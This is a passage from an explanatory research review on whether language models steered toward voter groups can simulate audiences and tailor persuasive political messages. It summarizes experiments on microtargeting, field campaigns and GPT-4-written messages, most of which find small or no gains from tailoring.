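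Many voters want both higher taxes on the rich and stricter limits on abortion. They are attractive targets for persuasion because neither side can count on their votes. The two studies suggest that a model given a persona prompt would imitate these voters badly, although neither study compared the models' answers with those of real people who hold such views.

A campaign could instead write its own drafts and use a reward model to choose between them. The easy way would be to name the group in an existing reward model's prompt. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tried this with seven open reward models and three ways of describing the group. The descriptions made almost no difference, and most of the models matched the group's opinions better without them. Adding the descriptions also made two models more likely to give the higher score to sentences that expressed a stereotype.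 All seven models are old, and newer ones may respond better, but a campaign would be unwise to assume that a reward model scores drafts as Catholics would just because the prompt mentions Catholics.

### Liking a message and changing one's mind

Suppose that all of these problems went away, and a model could predict every opinion that bakers hold. It would still be unclear which message to send them, because a message can do well or badly in two different ways:

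- **Liking** is the average rating that members of the group give the message.
- **Change** is the message's persuasive effect within the group.

An ordinary opinion poll can't measure change, because it shows only what people think when they haven't seen the message.

Suppose a campaign has two messages meant to persuade bakers to support a 4 a.m. bus funded by a small local tax.

| Message | Liking (out of 10) | Change in support for the bus |
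|---|---|---|
| "Without its bakers, this town would have no breakfast." | 9 | 0 points |
| "The bus would cost you $2 a month, less than one taxi to an early shift." | 6 | 5 points |

Bakers like the first message because they already believe it, but it gives them no reason to want a bus. The second is less pleasant because it mentions a tax, but it gives them new information. If the campaign asks a steered model which message sounds more like what bakers think, the campaign will wrongly send the first.

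How much people like a message is some guide to whether it will persuade them. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports that earlier research found people's views of a message often correlate with how much it persuades them.

*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* describes a case from early in the COVID-19 pandemic in which people's ratings of messages did not match the messages' effects. In two pretests, participants rated several short messages as significantly more persuasive than a standard one. The researchers then randomly assigned people to four messages. In one study, all four made people more willing to follow public health guidelines than no message did, but across three studies, none consistently beat the standard message. A message that appealed to reciprocity had looked promising but showed no significant advantage when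 the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later.

Asking a steered model whether it supports a message has the same weakness as asking people for ratings. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) had models with and without partisan personas evaluate real political messages. The personas made endorsements more polarized, especially for messages that used persuasion techniques. The personas may imitate partisans accurately, since partisans tend to like their own side's messages. But a model playing a Democrat may endorse a message only because the conclusion already fits the persona's views, not because the message is persuasive.

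Fitting the group can also help. Suppose most bakers oppose the tax. A third message might read, "Office workers get a bus when they need one, and so should you." It supports a position that bakers dislike by appealing to their existing belief that early risers deserve the same treatment as everyone else. Wording can help too, since people may dismiss an argument that sounds as if it came from an outsider.

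A steered model could help work out which values and expressions the group already accepts. To help with persuasion, it would need to match the group on nearly everything except the point at issue, and to identify which of the group's values bear on that point. The evidence about connections between opinions matters here because a model that treats everyone with left-wing economic views as socially progressive might appeal to a value that the voters don't hold.

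A reward model like the one Hackenburg and colleagues built wouldn't have to rely on fit, but building one requires records of real people changing their minds, which polls don't provide.

### Can a simulated audience predict a message's effect?

A campaign without such records could try to simulate an experiment. It would create artificial voters with the group's characteristics, include the message in half of their prompts and ask all of them the same survey question. The difference between the two halves' average answers would be the message's predicted effect. Because simulating voters costs little, the campaign could test hundreds of drafts this way.

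Checking such a simulation in the natural way, by comparing its answers with real people's, can be badly misleading. Suppose bakers' real support for the bus is 50 out of 100 without the message and 54 with it, so the effect is 4 points. A model that predicts 70 and 74 overstates bakers' support by 20 points but gets the effect exactly right. A model that predicts 51 and 51 is never off by more than 3 points, but it misses the effect completely, so it would be worthless for choosing messages despite matching bakers' opinions much better.

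The most encouraging evidence comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026). The researchers collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects, and had GPT-4 simulate the participants. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. They remained accurate for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization alone can't explain the accuracy.

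GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects. This matters less for a campaign that only wants to know which message is best, provided that the model exaggerates all of them about equally. A bigger problem is that GPT-4's predictions were less accurate for 15 megastudies, large experiments that test many interventions at once. Choosing between twenty messages about the same policy is more like a megastudy. But GPT-4 still predicted the megastudy results about as well as the pooled forecasts of experts.

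The system in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) predicted the outcomes of 276 experiments on behavior outside the laboratory with 78% accuracy. It was less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which come up regularly in election campaigns.

None of this shows that models can predict how a message's effect differs between groups, and tailoring depends entirely on such differences. If each message worked equally well on every group, the best generic message would also be the best message for each group.

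Statisticians call this kind of difference an interaction, meaning that the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, a message might persuade Republicans but not Democrats. In *A Large-Scale Replication of Psychological Experiments with LLMs* (2024), GPT-4 played the participants in 154 psychology experiments. It reproduced 76% of the main effects, which are average effects across everyone, but only 47% of the interactions. That is not a good sign for tailoring messages to groups, though it is not a direct test of predictions about groups, because an interaction can involve any two factors. Interactions also take many more participants to measure reliably, and some of the original findings may have been wrong.

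### When a better match makes predictions worse

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested whether the models that imitate people best also predict persuasion best. It used data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 climate interventions or none. Three inexpensive models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) received the participants' profiles and predicted their belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

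The models predicted individual answers about as well as two simple statistical methods, with average errors of 24 to 26 points compared with 23 to 24. But their errors in predicting the effects of the interventions were about twice as large, averaging 8.7 to 9.4 points compared with 4.3 to 4.4. Across countries, there was almost no relationship between how realistic a model's answers were and how accurately it estimated the effects (a correlation of 0.10).

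Li and Ji then tried to improve the prompts. In one version, they showed the models example answers from similar respondents, which is close to the few-shot steering a campaign might use. This version produced the most realistic answers from all three models, but it made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the predicted effect on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

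Another prompt had the models reason about how a person's values lead to beliefs and then to norms about how to act. It did not reliably make the answers more realistic, but it reduced the error in the predicted effects in eight of the nine combinations. The average error fell to between 5.4 and 5.8 points. Someone with only ordinary survey data would have picked the first prompt, because that data can't be used to measure how well a model predicts effects.

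This is probably the strongest evidence against treating opinion match as a measure of persuasive power. It does not prove that Group Preference Optimization (GPO) would have the same problem, since Li and Ji did not test GPO, which learns from examples differently. But a campaign that used GPO would need other evidence that its predictions about messages were accurate.

The models were especially bad at predicting action, and they greatly exaggerated how consistently people act on their beliefs. Among real participants, the correlation between believing in climate change and taking environmental action was 0.11. In the models' answers, it was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values. When Li and Ji rewrote three of the interventions to argue the opposite, GPT-4o-mini's predictions about attitudes generally shifted in the right direction, but its predictions about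 action followed no consistent pattern. A campaign trying to raise turnout or donations should therefore trust such simulations even less than one trying to change opinions.

An average error of several points is also much larger than the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues gained by giving a model personal information. Some errors would cancel out when a campaign compares two messages, because the model might overestimate both, and better models would presumably make smaller errors. But detecting a half-point advantage for one group would take far more accuracy than Li and Ji found.

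Training models on experiments instead of polls might improve them. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) used 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. On studies the model had not seen, its predicted spread of answers was 36% closer to the real one. This result measures realism, so by itself it doesn't show that the model would choose better messages. But the approach is more promising than training on polls, because the data include people who saw different things and answered differently as a result.

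### How good are the human experts?

A simulated audience can be useful to a campaign without being very accurate, as long as it outperforms the alternative, which is often a consultant's judgment.

*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested how well practitioners and members of the public could predict the persuasiveness of 172 campaign messages about 21 political issues. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that the practitioners, who came from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organizations, did no better than the public. Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that neither group did much better than chance.

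This seems to conflict with the finding that pooled human forecasts are fairly accurate. One likely explanation is that pooling cancels out many individual mistakes. Another is that the messages in a campaign's shortlist may all have similar effects, which would make them hard for both people and models to rank. GPT-4's success across a wide range of experiments therefore doesn't guarantee that it could sort 172 campaign messages better than the practitioners did.

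People also struggle to predict effects on particular groups. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, behavioral science practitioners and laypeople forecast how well seven messages would encourage mask-wearing among Republicans and Democrats. The forecasts correlated with the results, and the experts did better than the laypeople, but everyone overestimated the effects. Their forecasts were further off for Democrats, whom the messages hardly affected. Perhaps many Democrats already supported masks, in which case the forecasters, like the baker campaign, mistook a receptive audience for a persuadable one.

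A campaign has a reasonable case for using a model to discard weak drafts, but a much weaker one for using it to choose which group gets which message. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026) describes simulated responses as an unreliable replacement for human participants and studies ways to use a model's predictions alongside human data. Campaigns would have to change little to do this, since many already test their advertisements on real people. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analyzed 617 advertisements that 51 American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 respondents.

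## Did targeting by group work before language models?

Targeting by group sometimes worked before language models, but less well than Cambridge Analytica's reputation suggests. In a large survey experiment, matching advertisements to groups worked better than showing everyone the best single advertisement. In a follow-up where the advertisements covered several issues, matching gave no advantage. Outside surveys, campaigns often struggle to change anyone's vote.

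### Three things that people call targeting

A campaign for the bakers' 4 a.m. bus could target voters in three ways. It could choose whom to reach, by delivering its leaflet only to streets where bakers live. It could tailor its message, by sending bakers a leaflet about early shifts and musicians one about getting home after a concert. Or it could mobilize supporters without changing anyone's mind, by finding people who already want the bus and reminding them to vote.

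People often confuse these uses, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, evidence that reminders raise turnout among bakers doesn't show that bakers need a leaflet written for them.

In *Persuasive Political Targeting*, Druckman (2023) reviewed the research on tailoring and found surprisingly little of it. Many of the studies tested a theory about what a group would like, with mixed results. In one study, messages about purity made conservatives more supportive of environmental laws, but in another, messages about religious morality did not increase their support for climate policies. Appeals to groups such as Latinos or born-again Christians barely persuaded members of those groups and put off other people who saw them. A language model that writes in one group's idiom could also put off people outside that group who see its messages.

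### Matching advertisements to people

In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues measured what worked on each group. According to MIT News' *Study*, they first randomly assigned more than 23,000 people either to watch one of many video advertisements about a policy or to a control group that got only basic information about it. One set of advertisements supported President Biden's immigration bill, the US Citizenship Act of 2021, and the other opposed a universal basic income.

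The researchers measured each advertisement's persuasive effect, both overall and among people with a particular trait. They then trained a machine learning model on these results to predict which of 26 messages would work best on a person with given traits, such as age, party and moral values.

They then recruited more than 5,000 new people and compared three strategies with a control group:

- The naive strategy showed each person an advertisement picked at random.
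- The single-best strategy showed everyone the advertisement that had done best overall.
- The tailored strategy showed each person the advertisement that the model predicted would work best on someone like them.

Tappin and colleagues call the tailored strategy "targeting", but everyone in all three groups saw an advertisement, so the strategy did not involve choosing whom to reach.

Druckman reports that, across the two issues, tailoring was about 70% more persuasive than the single best advertisement and three times as persuasive as a random one. So if a random advertisement had moved people by 1 point, the best one would have moved them by about 1.8 points and the tailored ones by 3. Showing everyone the best advertisement would therefore have added about 0.8 points over a random one, and tailoring would have added about 1.2 more.

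The gain from tailoring depended heavily on the issue. For the immigration bill, tailored advertisements were more than twice as persuasive as the single best one, according to *Political micro targeting peril or fizzer*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Since the average gain was about 70%, the gain on basic income must have been smaller.

In another experiment, the researchers also varied the issue, so different people might see advertisements on different subjects. Tailoring did slightly worse than showing everyone the best advertisement, though it still clearly beat choosing one without any testing. This result fits poorly with the popular picture of microtargeting, in which a party finds out what each voter cares about and talks only about that.

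### One trait was enough

Tailoring to a single trait, such as party, worked as well as tailoring to as many as four. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that they "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works", because tailoring to more traits added no benefit.

This result makes steering look more useful to a campaign. If party alone is enough, steering toward Republicans or Democrats might capture most of the available gain, and steered models distinguish these two groups better than any others. A campaign would have needed far more data than published polls provide if most of the benefit of tailoring had come from combinations such as "religious women under 30 who own guns".

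The experiment had little data on narrow groups, so it may be too early to conclude that they don't matter. Dividing 23,000 people evenly among 26 messages leaves fewer than 900 per message. Splitting those people into three groups by party leaves about 300 in each, and splitting each group by gender and three age ranges leaves about 50. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a comparison of two advertisements with 50 viewers each has a margin of error of about 10 points, much larger than the effect of a typical advertisement. A machine learning model can reduce this uncertainty by pooling data from similar people, but it may still have missed real differences between small groups.

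In principle, a language model could fill this gap by predicting how small groups would react. But Tappin and colleagues got their gain by using thousands of people's reactions to real advertisements, and a model steered with opinion polls would not have that data.

### How much do advertisements differ?

Testing and tailoring messages can help only if some messages work better than others. Hewitt and colleagues measured how much real advertisements differ in effectiveness, using 146 experiments that American campaigns ran through the company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. They had every such test of a candidate advertisement from those years, including failures that campaigns might have preferred to hide. All the advertisements supported Democrats or attacked Republicans.

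In each experiment, some people watched a campaign video and others watched a public service announcement on a topic such as texting while driving. Both groups then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Elections | Average effect | Standard deviation of the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
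| 2020, other than presidential | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The standard deviation was about half the average effect, so advertisements were often 50% better or worse than average. In the presidential race, however, this difference was less than half a point.

Research assistants recorded whether each video was positive or negative, made viewers angry or enthusiastic, featured ordinary people, cited facts and so on. None of these features reliably predicted which advertisements would work better. Only one of 39 comparisons gave a consistent result across elections: in 2020, "pushy" advertisements did more for a candidate's favorability, but they did not consistently do more for voting intentions.

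Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend testing, and they simulated how many votes it would gain a typical Senate campaign. They assumed that untested advertising wins one vote for every $200 spent. With an advertising budget of $1 million, testing would gain the campaign 1,581 extra votes, an increase of about a third. With $5 million, it would gain 15,197, an increase of about 60%. Richer campaigns benefit more because they can afford more tests and can show the best-performing ad to more people.

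These figures hold only if an advertisement that does 50% better in a survey also does 50% better in a real election. As far as the researchers know, nobody has tested that assumption. Four of them had a financial interest in Swayable, which sells these survey tests.

The main consequence for tailoring is that a tailored message has to beat the winner of such tests, not an average advertisement. Stafford writes in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that David Broockman, one of Hewitt's co-authors, thinks campaigns put too much effort into personalizing messages and too little into testing them.

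### A larger effect, six days before an election

One experiment, reported in Jacobs-Harukawa's *Does Microtargeting Work?*, found much larger effects than these. On October 28, 2020, it tested five real Trump campaign advertisements that attacked Biden. One claimed that he would take people's guns, and another accused him of neglecting veterans. About 1,400 people saw one of the five at random. A model trained on their answers then used nine characteristics, such as age, race, income and ideology, to predict which advertisement would hurt Biden most with each of another 845 people, and each person saw that advertisement.

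Among people who supported neither party and had not yet voted, the tailored advertisements increased the share who disliked Biden by 8.7 percentage points and reduced the share who intended to vote for him by 7.1 points, compared with random advertisements. They had no significant effect on Democrats, Republicans or the sample as a whole.

There are several reasons to doubt that tailoring is this powerful:

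- The large effects come from only 586 people, and they are two of the nine results for different parties and outcomes. The other seven were not significant.
- The fall in voting intention was no longer significant under a different standard statistical method.
- The people who saw random advertisements took the survey first, so the two groups might have differed in some way. They were less than an hour apart, though, and several checks found no important differences.
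- Jacobs-Harukawa deliberately chose advertisements aimed at different audiences, none of which seemed likely to beat all the others. That gives tailoring its best chance.

The experiment also had no group that saw only the single best advertisement, so it did not measure the gain from tailoring directly. Jacobs-Harukawa tried to separate the benefit of better matching from the benefit of showing the better advertisements more often, and attributed 98% of the effect on unaligned voters to matching. If that is right, showing everyone the same advertisement would have achieved little of the effect. The result is worth repeating with a larger sample, but it comes from one subgroup in one experiment, which is weak evidence on which to base a campaign.

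### What happens outside surveys?

People in a survey experiment have to watch the advertisement, and researchers usually ask for their opinion right afterwards. At home, they might look away, see an opponent's advertisement next, or forget it by election day. Field experiments avoid these problems by delivering messages in the real world and measuring the results later.

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 40 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017) and found that, on average, contact from a campaign had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. They then ran nine experiments of their own, and the average effect was again zero.

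A campaign can persuade some people even when its average effect is zero. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes how the group Working America found such people by running field experiments early in the campaign. In one state, using the results to decide whom to talk to produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls, experience and intuition.

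That large gain came from choosing whom to reach, not from tailoring the message. The method that did worse used polls, which is also a bad sign for steering.

Some campaigns have used surveys to find people who might change their vote over a single issue, such as abortion, and then contacted them about only that issue. Mother Jones puts the average effect in Kalla and Broockman's review at about 1.65 percentage points. This method combines choosing whom to reach with choosing what to say, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring the message. The method also applies to very few voters, and finding them is expensive.

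Field experiments might underestimate persuasion because they often add only a few messages to the hundreds that voters already see. One pollster compared this to testing whether potato chips are unhealthy by giving people a single chip. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues avoided this problem in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* by studying an entire $8.9 million digital campaign against Trump, which ran for eight months in five closely fought states in 2020. People in the treatment group received its advertisements an average of 754 times.

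The campaign had almost no effect on overall turnout (an estimated change of −0.06 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.30 to 0.17). It raised turnout by 0.4 points among people who leaned toward Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned toward Trump, though the difference between the groups was barely statistically significant. The researchers could not see how people voted, so the campaign may have changed some votes without changing turnout. Still, 754 advertisements per person had so little effect on turnout that it is hard to believe one slightly better-worded advertisement would have a large effect.

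### Getting supporters to vote, or opponents to stay home

Campaigns have had more success mobilizing people, at least in person. Enos and Fowler (2015) estimated that the 2012 presidential campaigns raised turnout by 7 to 8 percentage points in the states they targeted most heavily. Traditional ground campaigning, such as knocking on doors, seems to have been the main reason. By contrast, *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports three field experiments in which online advertisements failed to increase registration, and notes that most earlier studies of digital advertising and turnout also found no effect.

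Tailoring might still make a mobilizing message better. Metson, in *The behavioural effects of individual-level message tailoring*, tested this on 9,293 people on a British pressure group's mailing list. Some got an ordinary email asking them to sign a petition, some a tailored one, and some a tailored one that said it was tailored. All three emails led to more signatures than no email, but the tailored email did no better than the ordinary one unless it announced the tailoring. Metson suggests that people take open tailoring as a sign that the organization listens to them. This result doesn't fit the usual fear that microtargeting works because people don't notice it.

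Campaigns can also try to keep their opponents' supporters at home. In *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) recorded the ads that a large sample of Americans saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election. Some ads told people to boycott the election or gave false information about how to vote. Non-white people in swing states saw the most of these suppressive ads, particularly in counties where most residents belonged to minorities.

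People who had seen such advertisements were 1.86 percentage points less likely to vote than similar people who had not. The researchers adjusted for 35 characteristics, but the advertisements were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may still have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. If the effect is real, it shows that choosing whom to reach can do harm, but not that tailoring the wording to each group made the advertisements more effective.

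### Can a small effect decide an election?

Targeting by group can change the result of an election if the election is close enough. Biden won Arizona in 2020 by 0.3 percentage points, and 35.1% of the state's voters were registered without a party. Jacobs-Harukawa argues that a 7.1-point fall in Biden's support among these voters would have changed the result. He would have lost about 2.5% of all votes, eight times his margin. So even if the real effect were several times smaller than the experiment's estimate, it could still have been large enough to change the result.

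But this calculation assumes that every unaligned voter in Arizona sees the right advertisement and remembers it until they vote, and that Biden's campaign does nothing similar in response. The experiment took place six days before the election, when about half of its participants had already voted, so many of Arizona's voters had probably voted by then too.

The gain from tailoring also shrinks when the advertisement is less persuasive. Suppose the best generic advertisement wins 20 votes for every 10,000 people who see it. If tailoring makes it 70% more effective, as in the experiment by Tappin and colleagues, it wins 34. A campaign that reached 100,000 people would gain another 140 votes, which could decide a very close local election but would rarely decide a national one. If the generic advertisement wins no votes, as the average field experiment suggests, a 70% improvement adds no votes.

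Tailoring can decide a close enough race, but so can almost anything else, including the weather. That possibility would give a campaign good reason to use tailoring if it were cheap, but it is a weaker reason to think that tailoring often changes who wins elections in general.

### Whom do parties target in practice?

Parties seem to target broader groups than the word "microtargeting" suggests. *The Direct Democracy Paradox* (Capozzi, 2025) analyzed 40,000 political advertisements that ran on Facebook and Instagram in Switzerland between 2021 and 2025. People saw them 560 million times, or about 100 times per eligible voter.

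Advertisements from the right-wing Swiss People's Party reached an older and more male audience than those of other parties. The odds that a viewer was a man were 36% higher. The Greens reached more women and more people under 35. Audiences also differed by region within parties. The Social Democrats, for example, reached mainly people over 45 in the French-speaking cantons but people aged 18 to 24 in Italian-speaking Ticino.

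These figures show who saw the advertisements, which depends on Meta's delivery system as well as the parties' choices. Even so, ordinary polls cover age, sex and language region well, so a party that wanted to steer a model toward its usual audiences would have plenty of data.

The parties mostly promoted their own favorite issues and avoided arguing about each other's. This may mean they were talking to people who already agreed with them. *Preaching to the choirs* (2026) notes that research has generally found that parties use online microtargeting to mobilize their existing voters rather than win new ones, although most of that research comes from the United States.

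Capozzi also found that Swiss referendums were more likely to pass when the "Yes" side had a larger share of the advertising views (a correlation of 0.39). This does not show that the advertising worked, because a popular proposal is likely to attract both more money and more votes.

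## Are messages that a model tailors to a group more persuasive?

The evidence so far suggests that tailoring usually doesn't make a message more persuasive. In four experiments that measured attitudes, messages that GPT-4 tailored to readers were no more persuasive on average than generic messages it wrote on the same issues. Studies that matched messages to people's personalities look more favorable to tailoring. But they relied on people's ratings of the messages and on what people said they would pay or donate, and most compared a matched message with a mismatched one instead of a generic one.

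### When GPT-4 knows who is reading

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, asked 8,587 Americans for facts about themselves, such as their age, religion, occupation, party and ideology. GPT-4 then wrote most of them a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. Chance decided which kind of message each person got:

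- For a tailored message, GPT-4 received between one and nine of the person's real details.
- For a wrongly tailored message, it received details that did not fit the person.
- For a generic message, it received no details.

GPT-4 was instructed to use the details to choose its arguments, tone and style, but never to mention the details. A control group read nothing. Everyone then answered five questions about the issue. The table shows the persuasive effect of each kind of message, in percentage points.

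| Issue | Tailored | Wrongly tailored | Generic | Tailoring gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 | +1.65 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 | −4.65 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 | −2.75 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 | −0.66 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 | −1.37 |

The tailored messages did significantly worse than the generic ones on China and NATO. The other two differences and the average loss of 1.37 points could easily be due to chance. The reported significance test implies a 95% confidence interval of about −3.6 to 0.8 points for the average difference, so the data are consistent with a true gain of half a point but not with a gain of two points.

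Each extra detail given to GPT-4 added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not significantly different from zero, and no single characteristic worked better than the others. People aged 46 or older responded more to the tailored messages than younger people did, but this was one of several subgroup comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance.

Using wrong details to tailor a message reduced its persuasiveness more than using correct details increased it. The wrongly tailored messages were half as persuasive as the generic ones, and on NATO they had almost no effect. A campaign with an out-of-date voter file might therefore do better to send everyone the same message.

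Hackenburg and Margetts call their generic version the "best message", but GPT-4 wrote it when asked to persuade someone, and they didn't choose it through a series of tests.

In the University of Oxford's *Effectiveness of large language models in political microtargeting assessed in new study*, Kobi Hackenburg offers two explanations. Tailoring a text may not be very effective, or GPT-4 may have been bad at it. He notes that even leading models could not always reproduce the opinions of narrow groups, "a capability which would seem necessary for accurate microtargeting". If the second explanation is right, better steering could make tailoring work.

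### The same arguments in different words

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear advantage for tailoring. They ran two experiments with GPT-4 in May 2024, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on teachers' political views in the classroom. For the tailored messages, they gave GPT-4 the reader's age, gender, race, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, location, party and ideology. GPT-4 argued against the person's existing position, while the control groups read or chatted about board games.

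In each experiment, just over 300 people read a generic message and about as many read a tailored one. Both kinds had roughly the same effect, about 2.5 to 4 points. Participants answered the same three policy questions before and after reading, so a fairly small sample could give a precise result. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably have detected a difference of more than about 1.5 points between the two kinds.

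The researchers also compared the texts. The tailored messages differed from the generic ones in presentation, but when another model summarized the main argument of each message in a sentence, the summaries largely overlapped. The researchers wanted this overlap because it separates the effect of tailoring a message from the effect of a better argument. But it also means the experiments mostly tested whether people prefer the same argument in wording chosen for them. A campaign might gain more by finding a different argument for each group.

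### Writing as a member of the reader's party

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to group steering, reported in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*. They had GPT-4 write in the language of Democrats or Republicans and adopt that party's beliefs, without naming the party. The 4,955 American participants, balanced between the two parties, each read a message on each of three issues: vaccine mandates, whether US elections are rigged, and deportations.

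The table compares messages written in the voice of the reader's own party with messages GPT-4 wrote without playing a role, and with messages in the voice of the other party. Positive numbers mean that messages in the voice of the reader's own party were more persuasive.

| Message | Gain over no role (points) | Gain over the other party's voice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics | −0.34 | −0.34 |
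| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | −0.33 | +3.69 |
| US elections are rigged | +2.55 | +4.26 |
| US elections are not rigged | −2.44 | −0.55 |
| Deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration | +1.48 | +1.21 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −1.06 | −1.41 |

On average, the role added 1.23 points to messages in favor of these three propositions and took 1.28 points away from messages against them, but neither change was statistically significant. The gain for "elections are rigged" looked significant by itself, but not after correction for multiple comparisons. However, two of the six messages were significantly less persuasive in the wrong party's voice than in the right one.

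The results may have been weak partly because GPT-4 did not imitate partisans convincingly. Participants identified the party it was imitating only 46% of the time. The experiment steered GPT-4 only with a prompt, and a model fine-tuned on a party's opinions might have sounded more like that party's members. We can't tell from this experiment whether a better imitation would have persuaded more people.

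GPT-4's messages written without a role beat those of professional political consultants by 3.0 points when arguing for a proposition and 2.4 points when arguing against one. The advantage came mainly from messages associated with the political right.

Models did less well in other comparisons with human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between models and people was 0.02 standard deviations, or about half a point if ratings have a standard deviation of 25. This difference was not statistically significant, and results varied a lot between studies. Only one of the 12 estimates involved personalization, so the average almost entirely reflects generic persuasion. The models tested, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are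 all now old.

### Matching a message to a personality

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favorable results for tailoring. In seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, GPT-3 and ChatGPT wrote messages for people with particular personality traits, moral values or motivations. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were significant.

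In one study of political messages, ChatGPT wrote five speeches in favor of action on climate change, each appealing to a different moral value, such as fairness or loyalty. Participants divided 100 points among the speeches according to how persuasive they found them. People who cared more about fairness gave more points to the fairness speech, and the same was true of loyalty and authority, but not of care or purity.

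In a stricter version, each of 320 people read only one speech, which appealed either to fairness or to loyalty. They still rated the speech as more effective when it suited their political ideology, but the effect on how much they would donate to the politician was no longer significant.

None of these political tests included a generic speech. Only the last study compared tailored messages with generic ones, and its messages advertised a weekend in Rome and a pair of sneakers. ChatGPT received the most distinctive personality trait of each of 297 people. Those who first saw a tailored advertisement for Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than those who first saw a generic one. The difference for the sneakers was not significant.

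Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite real political advertisements that had run on Facebook in the UK. Each model wrote one version for people who are very open to new experiences and one for people who prefer the familiar. About 800 people rated ten advertisements from each model on a five-point scale of persuasiveness. With ChatGPT, people gave higher ratings to advertisements that suited their personality, but the effect was less than half as large as in the researchers' earlier tests of unedited advertisements. With GPT-3, the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

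Simchon and colleagues calculate that matching could persuade an extra 2,490 of every 100,000 people who see an advertisement, enough to decide a close election. But they counted people as "persuaded" if their rating of the advertisement rose past the midpoint of the scale, and did not measure whether these people had changed their minds about anything. They defend using ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. At that correlation, ratings are a useful hint, but they would account for only about a sixth of the variation in either.

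### When does tailoring work?

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who had worked together on the personality studies, argued in a letter responding to Hackenburg and Margetts that researchers should ask when AI can make tailored persuasion more effective, not whether it can. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts write that the letter gave two possible reasons why their experiment found no advantage from tailoring: GPT-4 had not tailored the messages enough, and it had received "simple sociodemographics" instead of rich psychological information.

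Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the first point. The tailoring in their experiment was evidently hard to notice, since people who read a tailored message were only about 4 percentage points more likely than those who read a generic one to say that their message would appeal most to someone "somewhat similar" to themselves.

They rejected the second point. Decades of research show that party, race, age and gender shape people's political attitudes, and campaigns can get this information but rarely know how extraverted a voter is. They also noted that their experiment measured attitude change directly, unlike several of the studies the letter cited.

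Teeny still thinks more detailed information would help. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) reports that demographic information may be too broad to be very useful, while information about a person's values and preferences should work better. But it also says that, for now, AI is more useful for deciding whom to target than for personalizing the message.

A model steered toward a group could learn the group's opinions and values from polls. Polls provide more information than a list of demographic facts, but much less than a personality test of each voter. If Teeny is right, the extra information should give steering some advantage over the prompts that Hackenburg and Margetts used.

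More information won't help if the model uses it clumsily, though. Matz and colleagues originally planned to give ChatGPT each person's full personality profile, but it tended to write one sentence per trait, so they gave it only the person's most distinctive trait. Hackenburg and Margetts suspect a similar problem with groups, where a model treats all Democrats or Catholics as holding the group's most common opinion and writes a stereotyped, off-putting message.

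### Why the results differ

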